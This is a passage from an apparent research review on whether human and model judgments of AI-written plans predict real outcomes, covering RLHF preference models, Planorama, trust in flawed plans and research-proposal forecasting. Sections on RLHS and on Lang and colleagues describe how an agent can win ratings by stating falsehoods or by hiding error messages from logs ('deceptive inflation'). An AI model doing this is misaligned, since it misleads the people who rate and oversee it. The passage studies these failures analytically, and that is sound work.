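If people's choices don't fit the model a developer assumes, the developer can try to change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in a similar delivery game. They showed participants each route's reward or regret, trained them to calculate it, or changed the wording of the question.

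Showing people the numbers moved their choices towards the intended model, whether that was reward or regret. Calculating the numbers requires knowing the true rewards, so this is impractical when the purpose is to learn them. Training also worked for both models, with ten people in each group. When people trained in one game and made their choices in another, only the training on reward had a significant effect. The researchers suspect calculating regret had tired the participants.

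The question's wording made less difference. With nine people per group, asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which they preferred moved choices significantly towards the reward model. Asking which route reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to choose by regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved choices towards regret, although the researchers had intended it to encourage a different criterion.

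Although these groups were small, the results suggest that judges have more freedom in how they answer "Which plan is better?" than a developer may realise. But a closer fit to the assumed model doesn't guarantee more useful votes. People trained to choose by reward did so, yet a system that learned from their choices performed worse than one that learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that choices by reward leave out.

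### Judging before the outcome is known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines foresight value as the benefit a person expects before the outcome is known, given their beliefs after reading the AI's output. The output can affect those beliefs, so a planner can get a better rating either by improving the plan or by making the judge more optimistic.

Suppose Plan A sends the robot to a kitchen that is locked, and a judge who doesn't know this values a delivered drink at 1 and a failed attempt at −1. If the judge thinks the kitchen is open with probability 0.5, Plan A has an expected value of 0. If Plan A also states that the kitchen stays open during office hours, and this raises the judge's estimate to 0.9, the expected value becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The plan will still fail, so training on such ratings rewards the false statement.

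Liang and colleagues propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. A larger language model played the customer and gave feedback either straight after the conversation or after learning something about how the purchase turned out. In a test with 200 people, each participant was given a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and talked to one of the assistants. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

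| Feedback during training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The measure of actual benefit was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with the maximum for the lowest available price. The regret rate was based on whether buyers chose to return the item, and is unrelated to the regret in Knox and colleagues' account. Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost equally, even though one was giving much worse advice.

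The experiment was about shopping advice, where one hidden fact often decided whether a purchase was suitable. A plan with many steps can fail in more ways, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes may need more elaborate simulations. But the same incentive exists whenever an agent describes its own plan to the judge who rates it.

A simulated outcome helps because the simulator doesn't receive the AI's output, so that output can't influence it. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator is inaccurate. But a planner can benefit from a consistent mistake in the simulation, such as leaving out a kitchen's lock.

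### Judges who see only part of what happened

Judges who wait for the outcome can still be misled if they can't see everything that matters. Lang and colleagues analyse an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all a person sees. The person forms a belief about what happened in each run and chooses the log they think reflects the better result. A standard learning system treats these choices as if the person had seen everything, so it learns to reward runs that look good in the log.

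Suppose a person would score a skipped installation at 0, a failure with visible errors at −3 and a failure with hidden errors at −5. An empty log could mean that the agent skipped the installation or that it hid a failure. If the person gives hiding a probability of p, an empty log has an expected score of −5p, which is better than −3 whenever p is below 0.6. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so suppression doesn't affect the score. The agent therefore learns to suppress errors unless the person is quite suspicious.

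Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where an agent gets a better rating by making people overestimate what it has done. Greater suspicion can cause the opposite problem, which they call "overjustification". In one of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the person tends to interpret silence as a sign that the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to produce a long log that the person would rather not read. They prove that, when each situation always produces the same observation, an agent whose training on such ratings leads it away from the best behaviour must show at least one of these two faults.

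The proof concerns completed runs, but someone approving a plan also has a partial view, because they usually haven't seen every file or web page the agent read before writing it. Leaving out a known risk could make the plan look better. Pages of unnecessary justification could also reassure a suspicious reader, but they would waste the reader's time.

A learning system can do better if it accounts for what judges saw and believed. In four small simulated tests, this led to the best behaviour in three cases where the standard method had failed. But some information may be missing from the votes altogether. Judges who see only the drink on the table can't tell whether the robot unlocked the kitchen or forced the door. Their votes can reflect only an average over the two possibilities, so even unlimited votes won't show how much worse they consider forcing the door.

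## Whether people prefer the plans that help them

A person choosing between two plans has to predict which will work better before trying either. Balepur and colleagues tested such predictions with Planorama, their interface for recording people's choices and performance.

### How Planorama worked

The experiment used 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions, all needing several steps to answer. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan, then corrected any that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Four language models from 2024 wrote the plans, two for each question. The researchers told them to make the plans accurate and quick to follow, to vary the strategy, detail or number of steps, and not to reveal any answers. The average plan had about three steps.

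Participants first picked the plan they expected to be more helpful, or marked a tie. The interface then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. It showed the plan one step at a time, next to a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia. Participants had 180 seconds and could keep trying until they got the answer. The researchers recorded whether the first attempt was correct and how long the participant took.

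The random assignment is essential because if everyone had followed the plan they preferred, nobody could tell whether the other plan would have helped them more. In total, 126 people made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times. About a third of the participants skipped the comparisons and performed much like the rest, so comparing the plans first does not seem to have affected how well people did.

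### One score for accuracy and time

Nobody can fairly try both plans for the same question, because after following one they know the answer. Different people therefore followed the two plans, and one group may simply have been better at maths.

To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In Planorama, an item is a question combined with one of its plans. The probability that a person's first answer is correct is

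P(correct) = σ(γ(θ − β)),

where σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, θ is the person's skill, β is the item's difficulty, and γ is how strongly the result depends on skill.

Suppose γ is 1, and two plans for the same question give difficulties of −1 and 0. An average person, with a skill of 0, has a 73% chance of success with the easier plan, since σ(0 + 1) ≈ 0.73. A more skilled person, with a skill of 1, has the same chance with the harder plan. If average people happened to get the easier plan and more skilled people the harder one, both plans would have the same average accuracy. Item response theory can distinguish the plans because it also estimates each person's skill from the other questions they answered.

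A second equation covers time, for correct answers only:

log(time) = μ + γ′(β′ − θ) + random variation.

People take longer when an item is difficult for someone of their skill. Both β and β′ increase linearly with a single underlying difficulty, which the model estimates from accuracy and time together. The two plans in a pair are for the same question, so the one with the lower underlying difficulty counts as more helpful. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they used accuracy alone, time alone or simple averages.

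### What preferences predicted

The researchers compared several ways of predicting which of two plans would help people more: the users' majority choice, GPT-4o's choice as a judge, scores from six reward models, and which plan helped a GPT-4o agent more when it carried them out with similar tools. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method picked the plan that helped people more, with ties counted as half.

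| Method | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority choice | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o agent's own results | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

Guessing would score 50%, and no method reached 63%. Of the 300 pairs, a majority of users preferred the more helpful plan in 152 and the less helpful one in 129. The vote was tied in the other 19.

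With only 150 questions of each kind, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the users may have been guessing or may have had a modest ability to choose well. GPT-4o's lead over them is less than 4 points across all the questions, which could easily be due to chance. Balepur and colleagues suggest that an outsider may judge plans with less bias than the person about to use them, but confirming this would take a larger experiment.

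The agent's results on trivia are the clearest evidence of a method that beats guessing. By carrying out a plan, an agent can discover that a search leads to the wrong page, which is hard to foresee from reading the plan. But the agent often did better with different plans than people did, so how helpful a plan is depends partly on who follows it.

The researchers also conclude that reward models are better at predicting which plans people like than which plans help them. This is clear for trivia, where the six models picked the plan people preferred in 63% of pairs on average and the more helpful plan in 52%. For maths, the averages were 58% and 56%, and only two of the six models predicted preferences better than helpfulness. The models agreed with one another on 73% to 91% of pairs, so they provide much less evidence than six independent judges would.

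All six did worse than a coin toss at predicting which plan would help the agent, with accuracy between 35% and 43%.

A majority could choose badly even if each person chose well for themselves. To test whether people did choose well for themselves, the researchers compared how they performed when randomly assigned the plan they had preferred and when assigned the other one. Accuracy and time rarely differed by more than chance would explain. This comparison doesn't rely on item response theory, so it is independent evidence that following one's preference brought little benefit.

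### What made plans appealing

To find out what judges were responding to, Balepur and colleagues measured five surface features of each plan: number of steps, words per step, words shared with the question, variety of vocabulary, and ease of reading. They then tested how well differences in these features between two plans predicted which one people or models preferred, and which one helped.

The table gives the adjusted R² of each prediction. This is the share of the variation that the features explain, reduced to account for the number of features. If the features have no predictive value, the adjusted R² is around zero and can be slightly negative.

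| What the features predicted | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Models' preferences | 0.371 | 0.578 |
| Helpfulness to users | −0.017 | 0.052 |
| Helpfulness to the agent | 0.004 | 0.031 |

Surface features explained over half of the variation in the models' preferences for trivia plans, but only about an eighth of the variation in people's. People may therefore have responded mostly to the plans' content, even though this didn't lead them to the more helpful plans.

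People preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. Models preferred trivia plans with more steps, but showed no clear preference about the number of steps in maths plans. Models also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and so did people for trivia plans.

Preferring brevity was sometimes right. In trivia, shorter plans were more helpful to people, and plans with fewer steps were also more helpful to the agent. The models' preference for extra steps was therefore misleading there, which may partly explain why reward models did so badly at choosing plans for the agent. In maths, no feature reliably predicted which plan helped.

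The researchers also read all 129 pairs in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. One trivia question involved the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. The two plans were similar, but one had people look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Most people preferred the second plan, but five of those who followed it searched for that phrase and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a film that flopped. Accuracy was 67% with this plan and 100% with the other.

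In one maths problem, a basketball player scored 345 points in 15 games, making 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game, and the task was to find how many three-pointers she averaged per game. One plan subtracted 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers from her total, which left 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, and then divided by 15 games to get 3. The other started with her average of 23 points per game, subtracted 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers, and divided the remaining 9 by 3.

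Most people preferred the plan that used totals, perhaps because it was more familiar. But only 30% of those who followed it got the answer right on the first try, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan. Totals are larger and need more arithmetic, so people have more chances to make mistakes.

Both methods are correct, and a validator would approve both. When Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, they found that people and the agent had usually made a mistake in carrying out a correct step. One person who had to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica" counted six letters instead of seven. A plan can therefore be feasible and complete but still unhelpful because its steps are easy to get wrong.

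### How strong the evidence is

Planorama tested an unusually difficult choice, because both plans in most pairs were workable. The researchers had checked the plans by hand, although a few faulty ones remained. The experiment also included attention checks in which one plan was clearly wrong, and only seven people failed these or the other checks, so most people can evidently reject an obviously bad plan. The main results are about choosing between workable plans, which is more like choosing between two versions of the key-fetching plan than between that plan and the one that goes straight to a locked kitchen.

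The measure of helpfulness is also noisy, because 4,388 attempts at 600 plans is only about seven per plan. Suppose one plan gives people a 90% chance of answering correctly and another gives them 80%. If seven equally skilled people follow each plan, the better plan will have more correct answers 55% of the time, the same number 27% and fewer 17%. If a coin toss settles the ties, the better plan gets the "more helpful" label only 69% of the time.

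In this example, a perfect judge would agree with the labels in 69% of pairs. A judge who picked the truly better plan 60% of the time would agree with them in 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.31, or about 54%. The users' majority also scored 54% over all 300 questions, so users may have been somewhat better at choosing the better plan than the published figure suggests. The actual labels also use time, which makes them more reliable than those in the example. But many pairs of plans may have differed by less than 10 points, which would make the labels less reliable.

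Correcting for noise doesn't make preferences much more useful, though. A person who picks the better of these two plans 60% of the time would average 86% accuracy with the plans they prefer and 84% with the others. The experiment could easily have missed a 2-point difference, but one that small would matter little to most users.

Some of the checks on the labels offer only limited reassurance. The researchers ran the item response calculation five times from different starting points, and every run identified the same plan in each pair as more helpful. This shows that the calculation is stable, but another group of participants might still produce different labels. When the researchers fitted the model to the first 80% of each person's attempts, it predicted accuracy on the rest nearly as well as before, but was much worse at predicting time.

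They also report that the better plan in each pair gave noticeably better results than the worse one, but they used the same attempts to decide which plan was better. Even if both plans gave people an 85% chance of success, the success rates of two groups of seven would differ by an average of 14 percentage points through luck alone.

Participants also had little reason to choose carefully. The 12 who were most accurate and fastest earned an extra $50, but choosing well didn't improve their chances of the bonus, because the interface assigned the plans at random. People who had to use the plan they chose might have read both plans more closely.

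Finally, the tasks were short, each had one correct answer, and no mistake had lasting consequences. Faults may be easier or harder to spot in a plan for a week's work by a coding agent. Newer models may also write better plans and judge them better.

### Evidence from newer agents

Two 2026 studies examined a related question with newer agents, but they compared ways of planning instead of asking people to choose between two plans.

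In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) had 24 people use a spreadsheet agent for tasks such as making a budget or choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. Each person did one task with an agent that started work immediately and another in a plan mode, where the agent asked questions and wrote a plan of up to seven steps before acting. People preferred the plan mode on almost every measure of creativity and collaboration. But the finished spreadsheets had similar features, and people were about equally satisfied with them.

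As in Planorama, people's preferences did not correspond to clearly better outcomes. But counting a budget's tables and categories doesn't show how useful the budget is to its owner. People may also have had good reason to like the plan mode, since they needed fewer rounds of corrections afterwards (1.4 on average, compared with 2.2), although the whole task took slightly longer. They answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 changed the agent's first plan. Their preference may therefore have come more from being asked what they wanted than from the plan itself.

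Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review plans for new features in a bookmarking app. Each developer used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for one feature and a new tool, Waypoint, for another. Waypoint sets out the agent's assumptions, decisions and planned tests in a document that the developer can edit and comment on. Developers rated the Waypoint plans as more complete and were more willing to let the agent carry them out (3.88 versus 3.38 out of 5). All but one felt that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

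Agents then carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. Sixteen attempts without a plan also passed, so these tests could not show whether the preferred plans were better. The tests also missed serious omissions. One agent passed them all despite leaving out the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

Waypoint did better on closer checks. Agents fulfilled 31 of the 33 requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of the 18 added to ordinary plans. An automatic check for mismatched data types passed for 15 of 16 Waypoint implementations and 13 of 16 ordinary ones. People's preferences therefore went with better work here, at least in some respects. But Waypoint also gave the agents extra instructions for carrying out and checking the work, so the plans may not account for all of the improvement. Developers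 and agents also took longer to review and revise Waypoint plans, averaging 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2 for ordinary plans.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write personalised research reports and found nine kinds of error that their model judges could not detect. They argue that progress on personalisation requires testing with real users. Their study was not about plans, but this argument fits with Planorama's case for measuring what happens when people use a model's output.

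### Trust in flawed plans

Most of Planorama's plans could work, and the coding agents passed the researchers' tests even without a plan, so we learn little from these experiments about whether people notice when a plan is likely to fail. To test this, He and colleagues gave 248 people six everyday tasks, three with flawed plans and three with sound ones.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Two groups could edit the plans and two could not. Within each pair, one group could supervise the agent's actions, while the other had to accept whatever the agent did. For each task, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. The researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details.

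On their measure of calibrated trust, a person scores 1 for trusting a plan graded 5 or distrusting one with a lower grade, and 0 otherwise. The average score is therefore the share of people who trusted the plan if it was sound, or the share who distrusted it if it was flawed.

| Task | Original grade | Calibrated trust in the four groups | Average grade in the two editing groups | Success without user involvement |
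|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0.11 to 0.27 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 0.80 to 0.97 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 0.82 to 0.90 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% |

Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would score 0 on the flawed plans and 1 on the sound ones, or 0.50 overall. The four groups scored between 0.50 and 0.51. The two groups that could not edit the plans give the clearest comparison, because they saw exactly the plans that the researchers had graded. On average, 87% of these people trusted the plan, whether it was flawed or sound.

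He and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72 between a plan's grade and calibrated trust, but this is largely due to how calibrated trust is scored. People who trust nearly every plan get nearly full marks on sound plans and almost none on flawed ones. The correlation between the grade and trust itself was only 0.06. A high calibrated trust score could also be misleading, because if 95% of an agent's plans were sound, someone who trusted all of them would score 0.95 even if they couldn't recognise a single flaw.

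The three flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, such as paying a bill. This makes it harder to separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality. But people tended to trust plans less when they perceived more risk, so the riskier tasks should have lowered their trust in the flawed plans.

A more serious problem is that the question was about the outcome, but the score depended on the plan's grade. The credit card plan left out a step for looking up the full card number, but the agent still succeeded 78% of the time when it worked alone. People who trusted this plan scored 0, even though they were usually right. The trip plan was sound, but the agent kept choosing an itinerary that didn't meet the request and succeeded only 6% of the time. People who trusted that plan scored 1 for a prediction that was usually wrong.

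The currency plan doesn't have this problem, because its flaw made every attempt fail unless someone edited the plan. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan listed both transactions under one main step. But the agent could perform only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 89% and 80% of people trusted it.

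The tutorial had explained that each step allowed only one action, but the plan would look complete to anyone who forgot that rule. As with the locked kitchen, only someone who had a particular fact about the situation in mind could see the mistake.

### When editing makes a plan worse

The plans got slightly worse on average when people could edit them. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and the average grade across the six tasks fell from 3.8 to 3.6 in one group and 3.7 in the other. The three plans that were sound to begin with all got worse. For the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when the agent acted alone and from 89% to 82% when people supervised it.

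Some decline was likely because a plan with the top grade can't improve. But the TV repair plan had room to improve, and its grade also fell. Only the currency plan improved significantly, and its success rate rose from 0% to only 10% in one group and 13% in the other. Editing would have been more useful if people had known which plans to leave alone. One participant commented, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

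Supervising the agent's actions was more useful in one case, the trip task, where people could see the itinerary the agent had chosen and compare it with the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people could not edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% when they could. More than three quarters of the trips still went wrong, but the mistake was visible at that stage. Reading the plan more carefully would not have revealed it, because it was not in the plan.

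## Whether ratings given before execution predict results

Planorama's participants were not specialists, and each task took them at most three minutes. Experts who judge proposals in their own field might predict results better. Research proposals offer a good test because they are a kind of plan. They describe a method and the experiments to run, and someone other than the author can carry them out.

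### Research proposals before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out proposals that experts had already rated. Human experts had written 19 of them, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written the other 24. All suggested new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce social bias or factual errors. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random proposal on one of them. Researchers could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. Each spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers then rated the papers. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether a person or a model had written each proposal.

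| Average rating, 1 to 10 | AI proposals, before | AI proposals, after | Human proposals, before | Human proposals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness rating given before execution was a forecast, while the one given afterward described how the method had performed against existing ones, with 5 meaning mixed results and 3 meaning mostly no improvement. Ratings of AI proposals fell significantly more than ratings of human ones on all four measures. Human proposals ended with higher ratings, but the difference across 43 projects was not significant. The experts' early preference for the AI proposals therefore brought no visible benefit, though it may not have done harm.

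Average ratings can fall after execution even if the best-rated proposals still turn out best, so the correlations matter too. The correlation between effectiveness ratings before and after execution was 0.172 for AI proposals and 0.022 for human ones. For the overall rating, it was −0.092 and 0.158. AI proposals rated more exciting tended to become less exciting papers (−0.321), while the correlation for human proposals was weakly positive (0.205). These figures are very uncertain because there were so few projects. The 95% confidence interval for 0.172 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the early ratings may have been moderately informative or useless.

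Reviewers' comments help explain why the ratings changed. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that the value of a proposal was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers also said little at this stage about missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements or whether a method would work more widely, but noticed these problems once they had experiments to read.

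Some proposals also contained steps that were impossible or too expensive. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six AI proposals included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. A planned study with native speakers was a major reason reviewers were excited about one of these six, and its absence was later criticized. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six proposals, ratings of AI proposals still fell significantly more than ratings of human proposals.

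The second set of ratings is an imperfect measure of results. Reviewers may have marked down a good method because of a poor paper, and only one researcher carried out each proposal. Si and colleagues also chose a narrow kind of research, new prompting methods, partly because people could test them in three months.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work better

Asking judges which of two ideas will score higher on a set of tests avoids some of these problems, because their predictions can be checked against the scores. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from published papers and recorded which method in each pair won on more tests. They then asked 25 researchers to predict the winners of 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair in their own area.

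The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Even the best researcher on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues identified afterwards from the same answers, averaged only 60.0%. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, not far above the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. It was also right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%) that compared unpublished ideas with existing methods. Those ideas came from the study that had supplied Si and colleagues' proposals. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this last result is encouraging but weak.

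Wen and colleagues seem too harsh in describing models without this training as no better than guessing, based on GPT-4.1's score of about 52%. They showed each model every pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25% under this rule, rather than 50%. The human experts answered only once per pair, so the rule also gives them an advantage in the comparison.

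Training on actual results improved accuracy, but GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed near 48% when the researchers trained it on its own explanations for correct predictions.

Other studies find that models predict results better than experts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), models distinguished a real abstract from one with altered results 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for experts. That task is easier than comparing two separate ideas. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had people and models rank new ventures before the outcomes were known. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best human expert and 56% for a crowd of online participants. A venture's success depends partly on whether other people like the idea, so it may be easier to predict from a description than whether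 a method works.

The most detailed test of current models comes from *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026). Five models predicted how 269 code changes would affect the scores of small machine-learning programs, given the task, the existing code and its score, and the exact code for each change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the actual score changes (R² = 0.49) and got the direction right for 82% of them. Kimi K3 did worst, with an R² of 0.13 and the right direction for 69%.

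The predictions were much better for some tasks than others. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another. Bansal and colleagues also asked for half the changes to be designed to worsen the score, so the results would cover a wide range. A developer choosing among changes that were all meant to help would probably find the results harder to predict.

In a separate test, two models carried out the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result with either model. The exceptions were mostly vague ideas that left important choices open, or attempts that failed for reasons such as a self-imposed time limit. If a plan is precise enough, then, its quality can largely determine the outcome.

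Judges can also do better if they see part of the execution. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models saw the first 20% of two training runs and predicted which would end with the better result. When they compared the runs directly and also had each run's settings and description, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 72% of 69 pairs and Claude Opus 5 on 94% of 39 pairs. When they forecast each run separately and the forecasts were compared, they were right on 54% and 62% of the same pairs. In another condition, GPT-5.6 Sol did better with separate forecasts (41%) than with direct comparison (34%).

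Several research groups want to use such predictions to decide which ideas to test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, trains a model to shortlist ideas by comparing them in pairs. A judge that doesn't know the results may shortlist the wrong ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) illustrates this with 26 early research ideas. It pairs the version of each idea that researchers eventually carried out with a rewrite by a language model that had tested nothing. A model judge preferred the researchers' version for novelty in 19 pairs and the rewrite in 3. For feasibility, it preferred the rewrite in 16 pairs and the researchers' version in 8, even though the researchers had carried theirs out.

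Nobody ran the rewrites, so some might have worked better than the originals. But letting a judge search the literature didn't solve the problem. The searches found work similar to the originals' specific claims, which made those claims look less novel, while several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything.

### Plan scores and success in a simulated household

The most direct evidence on agents' plans comes from Oota and colleagues, who used ALFWorld, a simulated household with 134 tasks, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. A model judge, Gemma-4-26B, scored each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing the execution, using a rubric adapted from Agent GPA. Its instructions were to judge whether the plan was a good strategy when written, "not whether it eventually succeeded". So the scores were not meant as forecasts, though a developer could easily use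 them that way.

Agents carried out the plans in five ways. With a predefined plan, the agent follows a fixed list of steps. With a sequential plan, it can revise the remaining steps after each one. A hierarchical plan divides the goal into smaller goals and assigns them to separate workers. Search runs up to four plans and keeps the trajectory a judge prefers. The general-purpose loop chooses one action at a time.

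| Way of planning and acting | DeepSeek-V4: score | DeepSeek-V4: success | Qwen3.6-35B: score | Qwen3.6-35B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Search | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |
| General-purpose loop | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |

For both models, search had the lowest plan scores and the highest success rate. This is only weak evidence that the judge was wrong, because the executors differed as well as the plans. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the sequential executor and the general-purpose loop had the same average score, but the sequential executor succeeded 16 percentage points more often.

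Search also benefited from making about three attempts per task. To measure this benefit, Oota and colleagues gave an agent without a written plan three attempts and had the same kind of judge choose one. DeepSeek-V4's success rose from 44% to 53%, which accounts for only part of search's lead.

The rubric may also have been unfair to plans that involve search. One such plan for heating a tomato has two paths, one starting at the fridge and the other at the countertop. A judge looking for unnecessary steps could mark it down, but an agent that doesn't know where the tomato is may need both paths.

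A better test is whether higher-scoring plans succeed more often when the model and the way of acting stay the same. Oota and colleagues report 20 correlations between plan score and success across tasks, two for each combination of model and way of acting. They range from −0.061 to 0.181 and average 0.03. With 134 tasks, chance alone would usually produce values between about −0.17 and 0.17, and only one of the 20 falls outside that range.

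### How often agents kept to their plans

A plan's quality can't affect the outcome much if the agent ignores the plan. For DeepSeek-V4 in the general-purpose loop, the share of runs that contained every declared step in order was:

| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web (website tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena (simulated websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 53% | 73% | 33% | 85% |
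| 4–5 | 37% | 39% | 26% | 69% |
| 6–7 | 21% | 31% | 16% | 64% |
| 8–10 | 0% | 10% | 21% | 45% |
| More than 10 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 25% |

Some of the figures for long plans come from very few runs. A longer plan also offers more chances to miss a step, so the general decline doesn't necessarily mean that agents lose track of long plans. If an agent kept each step independently with a probability of 0.8, it would keep every step of a four- or five-step plan about 37% of the time and every step of a six- or seven-step plan about 23% of the time. DeepSeek-V4's results on ALFWorld are close to these figures, but Qwen3.6-35B's rate fell more steeply.

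Giving the general-purpose loop a plan hardly changed its success rate on ALFWorld. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 48% of tasks with a plan and 44% without one, and Qwen3.6-35B succeeded on 54.0% with a plan and 53.5% without one. Since having a plan made so little difference, improving the plan probably wouldn't help much either.

But departures from the plan can't fully explain the low correlations. The predefined executor follows its plan without changing it, and it completed about 87% of the steps before reaching the action limit. Its four correlations still ranged from −0.031 to 0.095.

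### Why a correlation can be low although plans matter

Nine of the ten average scores in the ALFWorld table lie between 2.44 and 2.84, close to the maximum of 3. Because scores are whole numbers, any plan without full marks loses at least one point, so an average of 2.84 means that at least 84% of plans got full marks. At most 21 of DeepSeek-V4's 134 sequential plans scored below 3, and the correlation between score and result depends on how those plans turned out.

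When most plans get the same score, a small correlation can hide a useful difference in success rates. Suppose 84% of plans score 3 and succeed 66% of the time, while the other 16% score 2 and succeed 53% of the time. A user would surely want to know about a 13-point difference, but the correlation between score and success is only 0.10.

Random variation weakens the correlation further. The standard attenuation formula is

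r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcomes).

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences instead of chance. The Agent GPA judge of plan quality had a consistency of 0.63 across repeated runs, which can serve as a rough estimate of the scores' reliability.

Oota and colleagues' repeated runs give an estimate for outcomes. With search, DeepSeek-V4 solved 91.8% of ALFWorld tasks in one attempt and 96.3% in at least one of two attempts. If every task had the same chance of success and the rest were luck, two attempts would solve 1 − 0.082², or 99.3%. If the task completely determined the outcome, a second attempt would add nothing and the figure would stay at 91.8%. The reliability is how far the actual result lies from pure luck towards that other extreme:

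(99.3 − 96.3) / (99.3 − 91.8) = 0.40.

The same calculation gives 0.38 for Qwen3.6-35B. Each attempt used new plans, so some of the variation counted as luck may come from differences between plans, and the reliability for a fixed plan may be higher.

With these values, the observed correlation would be √(0.63 × 0.40), or about half, of the true one. This reduction alone can't explain the results, because a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as 0.25, which a test with 134 tasks would usually detect.

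The lack of bad plans makes the problem worse. If a group of plans has only a fraction u of the usual spread in quality, a correlation of r among all plans becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

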